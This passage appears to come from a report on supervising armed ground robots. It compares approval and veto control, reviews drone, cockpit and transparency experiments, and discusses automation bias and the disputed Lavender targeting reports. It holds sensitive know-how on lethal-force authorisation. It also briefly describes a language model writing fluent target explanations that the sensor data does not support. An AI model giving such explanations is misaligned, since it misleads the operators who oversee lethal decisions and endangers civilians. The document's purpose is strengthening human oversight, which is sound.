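| Veto window | Windows that close before she can look | Windows in which she can finish her check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One-third | None |
| 20 seconds | None | One-third |
| 30 seconds | None | Two-thirds |
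| 40 seconds | None | All |

In the earlier example at dusk, checking a request to fire took 45 seconds. If every request took that long, four robots would create 180 seconds of work every 120 seconds. In an hour, the operator could check only 80 of the 120 requests. Under approval control, the robots would not act on the other 40, which could be serious if, for example, one concerned a gunman about to shoot at a patrol. Under veto control, at least 40 actions would go ahead unchecked.

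Approval control does not solve the overload. To keep up, she would have to cut each check to 30 seconds and work without a pause, and the easiest way to do that is to stop looking at the surroundings. The station would still record that a human had approved every action. A designer can prevent this by reducing the number of requests. With two robots, she could spend 45 seconds on each check and be busy for 90 of every 120 seconds.

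### What the drone experiments found

The arithmetic assumes that operators check everything properly when they have time. Experiments on what people do in practice appear to give conflicting results.

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual, approval and veto control in a simulation in which each participant controlled one, two or four drones. The decision aid was either always right or right 95 per cent of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, participants destroyed the most targets per missile fired under approval control, and their drones had the highest survival rate. Situation awareness was highest under approval control, lower under manual control and lowest under veto control. It fell in all three modes as the number of drones rose, most steeply under manual control.

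With the 95 per cent aid, participants reported a higher workload under approval control than under veto control, because they double-checked the aid's proposals. Some of this extra workload is desirable for human oversight, since an aid that is wrong one time in 20 needs checking.

Ruff and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004 with two or four drones. The software proposed new routes and identified targets. Under veto control, it carried out its proposals after a fixed time unless the participant overruled it. This time approval control did not perform significantly better. The researchers had expected veto control to relieve people under time pressure, but as time pressure increased, participants reported a higher workload under veto control and about the same workload under approval control. However, participants hardly used the aid in any condition, so the experiment provides little evidence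 about which form of control is better.

A third experiment seems at first to favour veto control for performance and to condemn it for safety. Cummings and Mitchell (2006), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each worked through two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Each participant used one of four levels of help:

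- Manual: a table of targets and deadlines.
- Passive: the same information as a coloured timeline.
- Active: the timeline, with warnings about busy periods ahead and advice on which deadlines to move.
- Super-active: the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself. Boxes on the screen gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

The four levels produced similar scores in the quieter session, but in the busier one, people with the active level scored significantly worse than the others. People with veto control scored highest on understanding the current situation, although the difference between levels was only marginally significant. They were no better at predicting what would happen next.

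Cummings and Mitchell also counted how often people destroyed a target that a commander had removed from the list. They report that people with veto control did this more often than people with the passive or active levels, and they suggest automation bias as the reason. Reviews have repeated the finding, but it is weak. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the full technical report on the experiment, show that the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). The 12 participants destroyed eight such targets in all, seven of them in the busier session. With three people at each level and about three chances each to make the mistake in that session, one careless person could have changed the ranking. People with the manual level, who had to fire every weapon themselves,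 also made more of these errors than people with the passive or active levels. The experiment gives better evidence for attributing these errors to a heavy workload than to veto control.

The comprehension scores need similar caution. The 2006 article says they came from questions that participants answered during the session. The technical report says the researchers dropped those answers because their validity was questionable and used an observer's ratings instead.

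### Why the results differ

The experiments tested different kinds of approval. Cummings and Mitchell compare their active level with Ruff's approval control, as do Chen and colleagues. But the active level gave advice about the schedule and never proposed a shot for the person to approve. At three of the four levels, the person had to fire the weapons. The active level's poor result therefore does not show that approval control is a bad way to authorise force.

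The active level highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and a button let people request a later deadline for a target. Requests almost always succeeded when made 15 minutes in advance, but never at the last moment. People kept pressing the button anyway, and tried to perfect the whole schedule while their drones waited for attention. A "remind me later" button on requests from the four road robots could have a similar effect if it lets the operator postpone hard decisions until they all come due together.

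The studies also measured performance differently. Ruff's 2002 study counted targets destroyed per missile, which rewards selectivity. Cummings and Mitchell's score rewarded destroying targets on schedule and assessing the damage, and subtracted points for mistakes. Software that automatically fires on time has an advantage on that score. Neither measure assessed whether the operator understood why each target was legitimate.

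Finally, skipping approvals may account for less of the time that veto control saves than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones waited for their operators and found that total waiting time was shortest under veto control. But across the experiment, 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one happened because the operator had not realised that a drone needed attention. Giving commands accounted for much less. A station that makes requests easy to notice could therefore save much of that time and still require approval. Veto control also did not clearly reduce operators' mental workload. Operators using it answered questions from their commanders about as slowly as those using the manual level, perhaps because keeping track of actions they were not carrying out took effort.

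These experiments weakly support using approval control for firing. Ruff's first study favours it, and the second is inconclusive. The third provides little evidence about approval control, although Cummings and Mitchell conclude from it that veto control may not be acceptable where a wrong action is very costly, and may suit missions such as reconnaissance. The stronger argument for approval control is that the robot does not fire if the operator fails to respond, whereas under veto control it does. This argument does not depend on the results of small simulator experiments.

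### Consent without checking

Requiring an operator's approval is not a safeguard if the operator doesn't notice what is wrong with the proposed action. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents, during which air traffic control gave instructions and the automated flight systems proposed to carry them out with the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly.

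The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially when time was short, and so did not stop the proposed action. They did worst when the automation was carrying out an instruction wrongly, and they were most likely to miss such an error when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame the automation's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. The pilots were trained on the aircraft they were flying, so inexperience alone does not explain these failures.

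Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all of them. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots often do not look for this change because they do not expect it. On the road, the operator might approve a request for Robot 4 to follow a truck and check that it is the right truck, without noticing that the route passes through a farmyard.

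Operators can also stop checking proposals when most of them are correct. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe work by Dunlap and others in 2006 on a system in which armed drones proposed targets and routes, and an operator accepted, rejected or replaced each plan. The system used approval control, so every plan needed the operator's approval. The operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation the drones killed more non-targets.

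Reports from Gaza describe a similar problem in a real war, although they concern software for choosing airstrike targets, not robots. On 3 April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the investigation relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, who said Lavender had helped generate lists of tens of thousands of potential human targets. According to the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen a person, or examine the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and would spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male.

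The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database", and its full response, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says that analysts must examine targets independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source, and nobody outside the military can say how widespread the practice was.

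If the source's account is accurate, the approvals were nominal, and only partly because the check was short. Checking that a target is male reveals the software's mistake only when it has marked a woman, so every man marked by mistake passes. The operator on the road in the earlier calculation also took 20 seconds over a request. Whether her approval means more depends on what she can find out in that time.

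### What to show beside a request

The operator should not have to open other pages or search a crowded one to find the evidence behind a request. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. A request to fire should therefore leave out unrelated readings such as battery voltage and tyre pressure.

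The pilots' failures suggest that the request should also list every action that approval will trigger. "Fire at target 12" is incomplete if Robot 4 will first drive 40 metres towards the houses to get a clear shot. The station could list the drive on a separate line and highlight that the operator did not ask for it. This would direct her attention to the kind of action that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed most often.

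The operator also needs to understand where the robot is. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a display for switching between two drones' cameras. The view rises from the first drone into a computer-generated landscape, pauses high above the second, and descends into its camera view, rather than jumping straight to the new picture. This helped people decide where to point the second camera. The results also suggested that the operator should control the overhead part herself.

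The automatic version took 7.5 seconds. Playing it before each of the four requests in the two-minute cycle would add 30 seconds to her 80 seconds of checking and leave her only 10 to spare. It would be worth the time if it replaced the 10 seconds she spent at dusk working out where Robot 4's camera was pointing, but it would be a poor choice for a second request from a robot she had just been watching.

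### How to give consent and take it back

With one-step consent, the operator presses a single button. This is fast and suits reversible actions, such as moving Robot 2 to another rise. Two-step consent, such as arming the gun and then authorising it to fire, protects against a slip of the finger but less well against a mistaken belief. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, arming and firing had separate veto boxes, and people with veto control still destroyed wrong targets. If the second step only repeats the first, the operator will soon press both buttons in one movement. The second step is more useful if it requires a different judgement. For example, the operator could first mark the man on the wide picture, which shows that she and the robot mean the same person, and then decide whether to fire at him.

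Batching, or presenting several requests together, reduces interruptions, which Chen and colleagues say are most disruptive while people are making a plan or assessing a result. If three of the four requests in each two-minute cycle are route changes, and the operator can check all three on one map in 20 seconds, her checking time falls from 80 seconds to 40. Requests to fire are different, because each concerns particular people. A screen with three faces and an "approve all" button would make it easy to let the evidence about the first man count against the other two.

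A minimum viewing time disables the "approve" button for a few seconds after a request opens. This would stop an operator from approving by reflex, and a 10-second minimum would not slow her down if a proper check takes 20 seconds. But she may wait for the button to light up without looking at the request. None of these experiments tested such a delay, so a designer would need to test whether it improves decisions or only slows them. The delay should never apply to "reject" or "stop", and the station may need an exception for an attack already under way.

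An operator may also learn something new after she approves a shot. Robot 4 may spend several seconds moving or aiming before it fires. During that time, she should be able to withdraw her approval with one press, even if giving it took two steps.

When an order not to attack a target arrives, the software should automatically cancel every pending approval for that target and notify the operator, so that cancellation doesn't depend on the operator's memory. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the wrong targets were ones that a commander had already called off. The commander's order appeared as a red chat message with a sound, and under veto control the software kept preparing the attack unless the operator acted on the message.

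The station should also recognise less formal attempts to stop the robot. Olson recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that made the aircraft climb away from the runway, and the pilots tried to continue the landing by hand. Pushing against the controls did not override the autopilot, so the pilots and the automation worked against each other until the aircraft stalled. If the operator seizes the joystick while Robot 4 is preparing to fire, she probably wants it to stop, and the station should put the gun on safe without waiting for her to find the correct menu.

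### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover one target, an area or a whole mission. With broader approvals, the operator gets fewer requests but knows less about the people each approval affects when she gives it.

With target approval, the operator approves firing at a particular man she has seen. Each request takes 45 seconds in the dusk example and requires a working radio link. With area approval, such as permission to engage anyone with a rifle on the road for the next hour, one decision could replace dozens, and the robots could continue if an enemy jammed the link. But she would consent before seeing any of the people, and the robots would count as autonomous weapons under the American directive. Mission approval also lets the robots choose the place and time.

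Broad approval suits actions that harm nobody if the software is wrong. The operator could approve all driving outside the village for the whole morning, and cameras could turn without approval. This would remove most of the requests in the two-minute cycle and leave her more time for the few that concern force.

But this arrangement means that the same robot follows different rules for different actions, and Ruff and Calhoun found that mixing levels of automation can confuse people. Operators in their experiments assigned tasks to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. In a busier follow-up, the mixed arrangement led people to act on false assumptions about what the automation was set to do. These experiments did not involve weapons or compare approval with veto.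 But if Robot 3 holds fire when the operator doesn't respond and Robot 4 fires, the operator will probably confuse the two at some point, and on the road that mistake could be lethal.

All four guns should therefore follow the same rule. If the station also uses veto control for driving, the driving notices should look and sound different from requests to fire, and no button should mean "go ahead" in one and "stop" in the other.

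## Designing displays that keep the supervisor aware

An approval screen helps the operator judge what a robot proposes to do, but many events on the road don't prompt a proposal. If Robot 3 turns its camera from a footpath to follow a dog, it sends no request, and the operator has to notice for herself that the path is unwatched. Experiments suggest that supervisors are bad at noticing such changes, even when warned to expect them.

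### How supervisors lose track

People often miss a change in what they are looking at if something else moves or flashes at the same moment. Psychologists call this change blindness. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, measured it in 16 young adults who supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground robot through eight five-minute missions. The participants identified targets in the drone's pictures, restarted the ground robot whenever it stopped, answered radio calls, and monitored a map of the targets they had identified. Eight times in each mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants were to press the space bar when they noticed.

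Participants detected 35.2 per cent of the jumps that happened while they were busy with the drone, and 13.3 per cent of those that happened just as the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. On average, they detected about two of the eight jumps in a mission. When the number of drone targets doubled from 10 to 20, detection during the drone task fell from 42.2 to 28.1 per cent. The participants were not trained operators, but the experimenters had told them to expect changes. The flashing bar was a proper alert about a robot that needed help, which is worrying for designers because a flashing request from Robot 2 could likewise make a supervisor miss a change near Robot 4.

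Operators can also see a change without connecting it to their plan. Chen and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30 per cent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. On nearly a third of the trials, they did not modify the plan when they should have. These errors were more common when pilots had an unreliable automated aid than when they had no aid.

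Changes in the automation's own mode are harder still to spot. In a 2001 study by Mumaw and others, pilots noticed only one of 32 unexpected mode changes (3 per cent). The sample is small, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the detection rate is below about one in six. On the road, Robot 4 might similarly lose its link for a few seconds and switch from "watch" to "return to last good signal". If the only sign is a small word in the corner of a window, the operator will probably not notice the change until the robot drives off.

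A robot can also follow its instructions correctly when the situation calls for something else. Chadwick tested this in 2006 with people supervising one, two or four ground robots, which made some contextual errors of this kind. The robots could not recognise these errors, so they raised no alert, and better fault detection would not have helped because the robots were working correctly. The limits of people's attention showed most clearly when they had to find and correct these errors.

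Messages from other people also draw supervisors' attention away. In 2004 Cummings found that instant messages distracted people supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles, who then knew less about the missiles when they turned back to them. Switching between tasks slows people's responses even without a message, by several seconds in the RoboFlag game.

Having too little to do may have a similar effect. Patel and Pinciroli (2019), in *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 14 pairs of students use eight real robots to move objects. In one condition, one member of each pair could only set destinations for the objects, and the robots worked out how to carry them. These participants reported less concentration and mental effort than when they could also direct individual robots. This is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that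 a supervisor who only sets goals will become less attentive. The study didn't measure whether participants missed anything, and the restricted condition also confined each person to one part of the job.

### Helping the operator catch up

One remedy is to give the supervisor less to do. In a second experiment with another 16 people, Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission. Participants then detected about 50 per cent of the map changes, compared with 23 per cent when they did everything themselves. They also correctly answered about 60 per cent of questions about the situation, compared with 30 per cent without the software.

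The experiment compared two ways of introducing the aid. In one, it came on for everybody, and in the other, only for people who had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes. Detection was higher in the second version (57.8 against 42.9 per cent), which Parasuraman and colleagues credit to adapting the help to the person. That explanation is doubtful, because the aid still came on in 60 of the 64 missions, at the same point as in the first version, so participants received almost identical help in both. The benefit of having the aid at all is much clearer, but people with it still missed about half of the changes, so the station also has to keep a record of changes for the operator to review.

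The form of that record affects how well people resume a task after an interruption. In a 2005 experiment by St. John and others, people monitored a map of about 50 aircraft, and the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds to simulate an interruption. Some participants then had a table of the changes, and selecting an entry highlighted it on the map. Others could replay the missed period as a video. People with the table resumed their task better than those with the video, who did worse than people with no aid.

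Scott and others argued in 2006 that the video tool had simply been badly designed. They tested a replay at ten times normal speed and another that let people jump to bookmarked events on a timeline. Both helped, especially when the task was hard. After a two-minute interruption, a replay at normal speed takes another two minutes, during which the operator falls further behind. At ten times the speed it takes 12 seconds, or 48 if she watches the recordings from four robots one after another. A list of six changes might take her 10 seconds to read. Together, the two experiments suggest showing the list first and letting her open a short replay from any entry. Scott and others also recommend leaving out events that are irrelevant to the operator's goals, since a list of every wheel movement would take as long to read as the video takes to watch.

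Interruptions can be made less disruptive. Ratwani and others found in 2007 that when the interrupting window was about 75 per cent smaller, and so hid less of the screen, people resumed their main task faster and returned more accurately to where they had left off. Dorneich and others used brain-wave sensors to estimate how busy people were, and rescheduled messages accordingly. This improved performance, though people temporarily lost track of low-priority messages. The workload estimates were correct only about 70 per cent of the time. A control station can use a simpler sign that the operator is busy: whether she has a request to fire open. It can then hold back routine chat until she closes the request.

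### Showing plans and ranking alerts

An operator needs to see what a robot plans to do in order to spot that it is about to do the wrong thing. In 2004 Furukawa and others gave people supervising a simulated, partly automated industrial process a display with dotted lines showing the automation's intended actions. These people could predict what the automation would do better than with a similar display without the lines, including in situations they had not met before. The obvious equivalent for a ground robot is a dotted line on the map showing its route for the next few minutes, with arrival times and the direction its camera will point. If Robot 4's line runs through a farmyard, the operator can intervene before the robot gets there.

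The displays in that experiment are ecological interfaces, which show the constraints of a task as a visual pattern, so that a fault appears as a break in the pattern. In an earlier experiment by Furukawa and Parasuraman, people with such a display detected more system errors than people with separate readings, although they spent less time looking at it. The station could use a similar display for the road, drawing the 2-kilometre stretch as a bar and colouring each part that a camera has covered in the past minute. When Robot 3 turned away to follow the dog, a gap would open in the bar, and the operator could see it without comparing four camera directions in her head.

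A display that keeps the supervisor aware is organized around the task rather than the vehicles. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems and concluded that existing displays did not meet even their current needs. They argue that supervisors of several vehicles would need to monitor goals and progress, but that developers tend to keep the displays they already have. Four copies of a single-robot screen would be a natural but poor design for the road.

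Extra graphics do not always help. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people directed four simulated robots to trap a moving vehicle. A visual aid showed how far the robots had strayed from the best solution, but it had little effect on performance, probably because the map already contained enough information. A 2007 study by Cummings and others gave people supervising four simulated drones a timeline of upcoming bottlenecks and a display of scheduling conflicts. Both were effective overall, but showing a problem without a useful solution was no better than showing nothing. The warning "Robots 1 and 4 will both need you at 14.10" is therefore more useful with an offer to delay Robot 1's route check by two minutes.

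Alerts are for events that cannot wait for the operator to look. Their ranking should depend on what will happen if she ignores them, and how soon, rather than on the size of the fault. Robot 2's battery at 15 per cent is routine if the robot can drive home, but urgent if Robot 2 is the only one watching over a patrol. The ranking therefore has to change with the mission, and somebody has to set it before the mission begins. An alert's prominence also has to match its rank, since a bright red battery warning can hold her attention while something worse happens elsewhere.

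How well people respond to an alert depends partly on the senses it uses. In 2009 Haas and others found that Marines using a display for a swarm of 40 small aircraft responded faster when it combined pictures with sound or vibration than when it used pictures alone. In a 2005 drone experiment, Gunn and others found that people detected more threats and raised fewer false alarms when a warning changed the physical appearance of a signal than when they had to interpret symbols.

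An alert also takes less of the operator's attention if it can be checked quickly. Barnes and colleagues report an experiment in which a software assistant for several robots tended either to give false alarms or to miss problems. People scanned for targets better with the assistant that gave false alarms. They could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map, whereas with the other assistant they had to keep checking the map for problems it had missed. Earlier research had suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses because people stop believing the alerts.

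### Transparency and its three levels

A dotted line shows where Robot 4 is going but not why. Naval operators in one programme questioned automated plans partly because they could not see how the software had arrived at them. Displays that explain the software's reasoning are usually called transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, describes the main scheme for designing them, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Jessie Chen and others proposed the model in 2014, adapting Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to what a person needs to know about a machine. The messages in the right-hand column are invented.

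| Level | What the display shows | Example from Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal, progress and proposed action | "Moving 60 metres east to watch the culvert" |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints, risks and rejected alternatives | "A parked truck blocks my view. The western route is closer to the houses" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely that is, and what it is uncertain about | "Clear view in 40 seconds. Depth of ditch on route unknown" |

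An operator may not need all three levels every time. Chen and others suggest that in an urgent situation the proposed action and its expected result may be enough, without the reasons. This would suit a robot dodging a falling tree, but it would work much less well for a request to fire, because the operator has to judge the reasons for calling a man a fighter.

An earlier model by Lyons adds how the machine senses the world. In his example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensor readings can discount its conclusions if someone has tampered with the sensors. The operator on the road would similarly want to know that Robot 4's label came only from the thermal camera, since a spade and a rifle may look similar in a thermal image.

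### What tests of transparency found

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran the most encouraging experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of simulated vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended one plan for each mission and offered another as a backup. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

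At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. At the next level, the agent also showed how factors such as speed and coverage had led to its choice. At the highest level, it also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table gives the results from Bhaskara's review. The figures in the first row are calculated from the increases reported there.

| Information shown | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
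|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The agent gave five right recommendations for every three wrong ones. The share of good decisions rose from about 68 per cent at the lowest level to 80 and then 86 at the highest. Showing the agent's reasons helped whether its recommendation was right or wrong, while showing its uncertainty helped almost entirely when it was wrong, which is when an operator's approval has to work as a safeguard. Workload and response time did not increase, but participants still accepted 19 per cent of the wrong plans at the highest level.

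Later results are more mixed. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) also reports that transparency improved performance, trust and perceived usability, but that showing uncertainty might lower both trust and perceived usability. Lower trust may be appropriate, since an operator should trust an uncertain label less. But a buyer who chooses a station by asking soldiers which screen they like may pick one that hides uncertainty.

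In another experiment from Bhaskara's review, conducted by Selkowitz and others, participants monitored a small robot accompanying a squad. They understood the situation better when the display included the robot's reasons and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty. The display marked uncertainty with half-transparent blocks and shaded areas around icons, and the effort of interpreting these symbols may explain the result. A plain sentence such as "I can't see what is behind the wall" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

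Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found a clearer limit in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

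In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for each recommendation accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. But also showing the age of the report removed this benefit. An hour-old report of fog is hard to use, because the fog may have lifted or thickened since. Wright and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent.

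In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons made little difference to how readily they accepted its recommendations. When they also saw the age of the report, they decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. One plausible reading is that explanations help most when the operator has no other way to check a recommendation.

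Transparency may also work less well for machines that carry out whole procedures. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on operating industrial plant. In the first two, transparent displays helped people working with automated components. In the third, an automated agent with its own displays took control of the procedures, and the benefit did not reappear. A robot that plans a patrol, drives the route and picks out suspects seems more like that agent than like an automated component such as a valve.

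### Overload and persuasion

Critics of transparency argue that extra information overloads the operator, and also that a good explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

The experiments only partly support the first explanation. If people had simply had too much information to process, they should have taken longer or reported a higher workload, but neither seemed to happen in four of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed. People did worse with information they could not interpret, like the age of the fog report. A number is worth showing if the operator can tell what to do about it. The age of Robot 4's video is worth showing because, when the video is 3 seconds old, the operator should wait for a fresh picture before approving a shot.

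Those studies may still understate the risk of overload on the road, where the operator supervises four robots. In the earlier example, requests kept her busy for 80 of every 120 seconds, at 20 seconds each. If each request also came with a 32-word explanation that took her 8 seconds to read, her checking time would rise to 4 × 28 = 112 seconds, leaving only 8 seconds to look at the map. A short reason beside the picture, with the rest available on request, would take much less time to read.

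Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment became better at rejecting the agent's wrong plans when they saw its reasons, contrary to the objection that reasons would persuade them to accept such plans. But they could check the agent against intelligence reports, and it was wrong so often that they had good cause to do so. An operator who has only the robot's picture and its explanation of that picture has no other evidence to check them against. The Uruzgan crew also had persuasive reasons, such as the idea that men without visible rifles had left them in the vehicles.

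This objection matters more when language models write the explanations. The agents in these experiments gave short prepared messages in a fixed format, so the results don't show how people respond to fluent paragraphs composed on the spot. A language model could write that a man is "carrying a rifle at the ready and moving tactically" when the image software has detected only a long object and a change of direction. The sentence sounds like a witness's report, but nothing in the data supports "tactically". The model may also give a sensible reason that the image software didn't use to choose the label.

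A designer can limit this by allowing the language model to describe only recorded evidence and linking each statement to the frame or sensor reading behind it. A description such as "Long object, about 1.1 metres, thermal camera only" is less vivid, but the operator can check it. The station should also show evidence against the label in the same place and type size as the evidence for it. An evaluator would then need to test the explanations on wrong labels in particular. If operators accept more wrong labels with the explanation than without it, the designer should remove it, even if operators like it.

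### One screen for four robots

The table sketches a screen for the operator on the road, with illustrative contents.

| Always visible | On request | Interrupts her |
|---|---|---|
| A map with the robots, their camera directions and their paths for the next two minutes | The reasons for a route or label, with the evidence for and against | A request to fire |
| The bar showing which parts of the road a camera has covered in the past minute | A fast replay from any robot | A change in a gun's state or a robot's mode that she did not order |
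| Each robot's gun state, mode and link quality in both directions | Battery, temperature and tyre pressure, unless they threaten the task | A robot heading for a no-go zone |
| A list of changes she has not yet reviewed | Older messages and changes | A report of a child or other civilian near a target |
| The control that makes all four guns safe | Forecasts of busy periods, with suggested delays | A gap in coverage that lasts more than two minutes |

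Interruptions appear beside the map so they don't cover it. Each change stays on the list until the supervisor opens it, so she can still find it if a flash elsewhere on the screen makes her miss it at first. While a request to fire is open on her screen, the station holds back routine chat and route changes but still shows the other events in the right-hand column.

Suppose a commander radios her for 90 seconds about a patrol. During the call, Robot 2 reaches its rise, Robot 1's battery drops to 40 per cent, and Robot 3 follows the dog. None of these interrupts her. When the call ends, the bar has a gap 200 metres wide, and the top line of the list reads "Robot 3: camera off footpath for 70 seconds, following animal". The battery drop is not on the list because it does not affect the task. She selects the line, the map highlights the footpath, and she turns the camera back.

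The replay cannot show her whether anyone used the path in the meantime, because no camera was filming it. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person could have covered about 100 metres since Robot 3's camera turned away. She draws a circle with that radius around the uncovered part of the path and uses Robot 4's camera to search the area inside.

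## Helping operators rely on the robot only when they should

Suppose Robot 4 finds a man beside the footpath during its search, and its software labels him "unarmed". The operator can accept the label and move on, or study the picture herself. She over-relies on the robot if she accepts the label when she would have judged better alone, and under-relies on it if she overrules a label that is better than her own judgement.

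Over-reliance defeats human oversight because an operator who always agrees with the machine adds nothing to its decisions. Under-reliance is easier to mistake for good oversight because the operator is visibly deciding for herself, but with less information than she could have had. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

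Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which people supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid improved both their fault-finding and their replies to messages, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of them followed it.

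### Why people misapply the rule for intervening

Under the rule given earlier, the operator should overrule the machine only when she is more likely to be right, but in practice she has to go by how confident she feels. Lee and Moray found that people tended to switch to manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and otherwise to leave the automation on.

The order in which information appears can affect whether people rely on automation too little or too much. In experiments that Dzindolet and others reported in 2001, people looked for targets with the help of an automatic recogniser. Those who made a decision before they saw the recogniser's answer tended to stick to their decision, even when the recogniser was better. When the answer appeared together with the picture, people tended to over-rely on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that both groups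 were saving effort, since reconsidering a decision and making one from scratch both take work. A 1993 study supports this explanation, because people in it over-relied on automation when they had several tasks, as the operator on the road always does, but not when they had only one.

In a 2007 experiment by Beck and others, 84 per cent of participants who knew that an automatic target detector outperformed them still tended to under-use it, apparently because they wanted to keep control of the decision. More accurate information about the detector would not have helped them, since they already knew it was better. On an armed robot, the wish to keep control is reasonable, and policy requires human control of the decision to fire. The operator can keep that decision and still treat the software's label as evidence.

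Operators also misjudge a machine from its record in two opposite ways. They lose trust in a reliable aid if its few mistakes are obvious, such as missing a target in plain view, even though it may still be better than they are at spotting targets they can hardly see. They trust an aid too much when it is almost never wrong, as did the operators of the armed drones described earlier, who got used to accepting the drones' plans. Better software therefore leaves the operator fewer mistakes to catch, but may also make her worse at catching them.

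### A 95 per cent accurate recogniser that is usually wrong

An accuracy figure on the screen can make the rule harder to apply. Suppose that the robots' software sorts vehicles into "hostile" and "other", and is 95 per cent accurate on both kinds. It raises an alert for 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and stays silent for 95 per cent of the others. Only 1 per cent of the vehicles on the road are hostile. These figures are illustrative, and for 10,000 vehicles they give:

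| | Software raises an alert | Software stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alerts, only 95 concern a hostile vehicle:

95 / 590 = 16 per cent.

About five alerts in six are false, because farmers and traders so outnumber fighters that the 5 per cent of them flagged by mistake are a much larger group than the 95 per cent of fighters flagged correctly. The share of false alerts depends on the traffic as well as the software. If 20 per cent of the vehicles were hostile, 83 per cent of the alerts from the same software would be correct.

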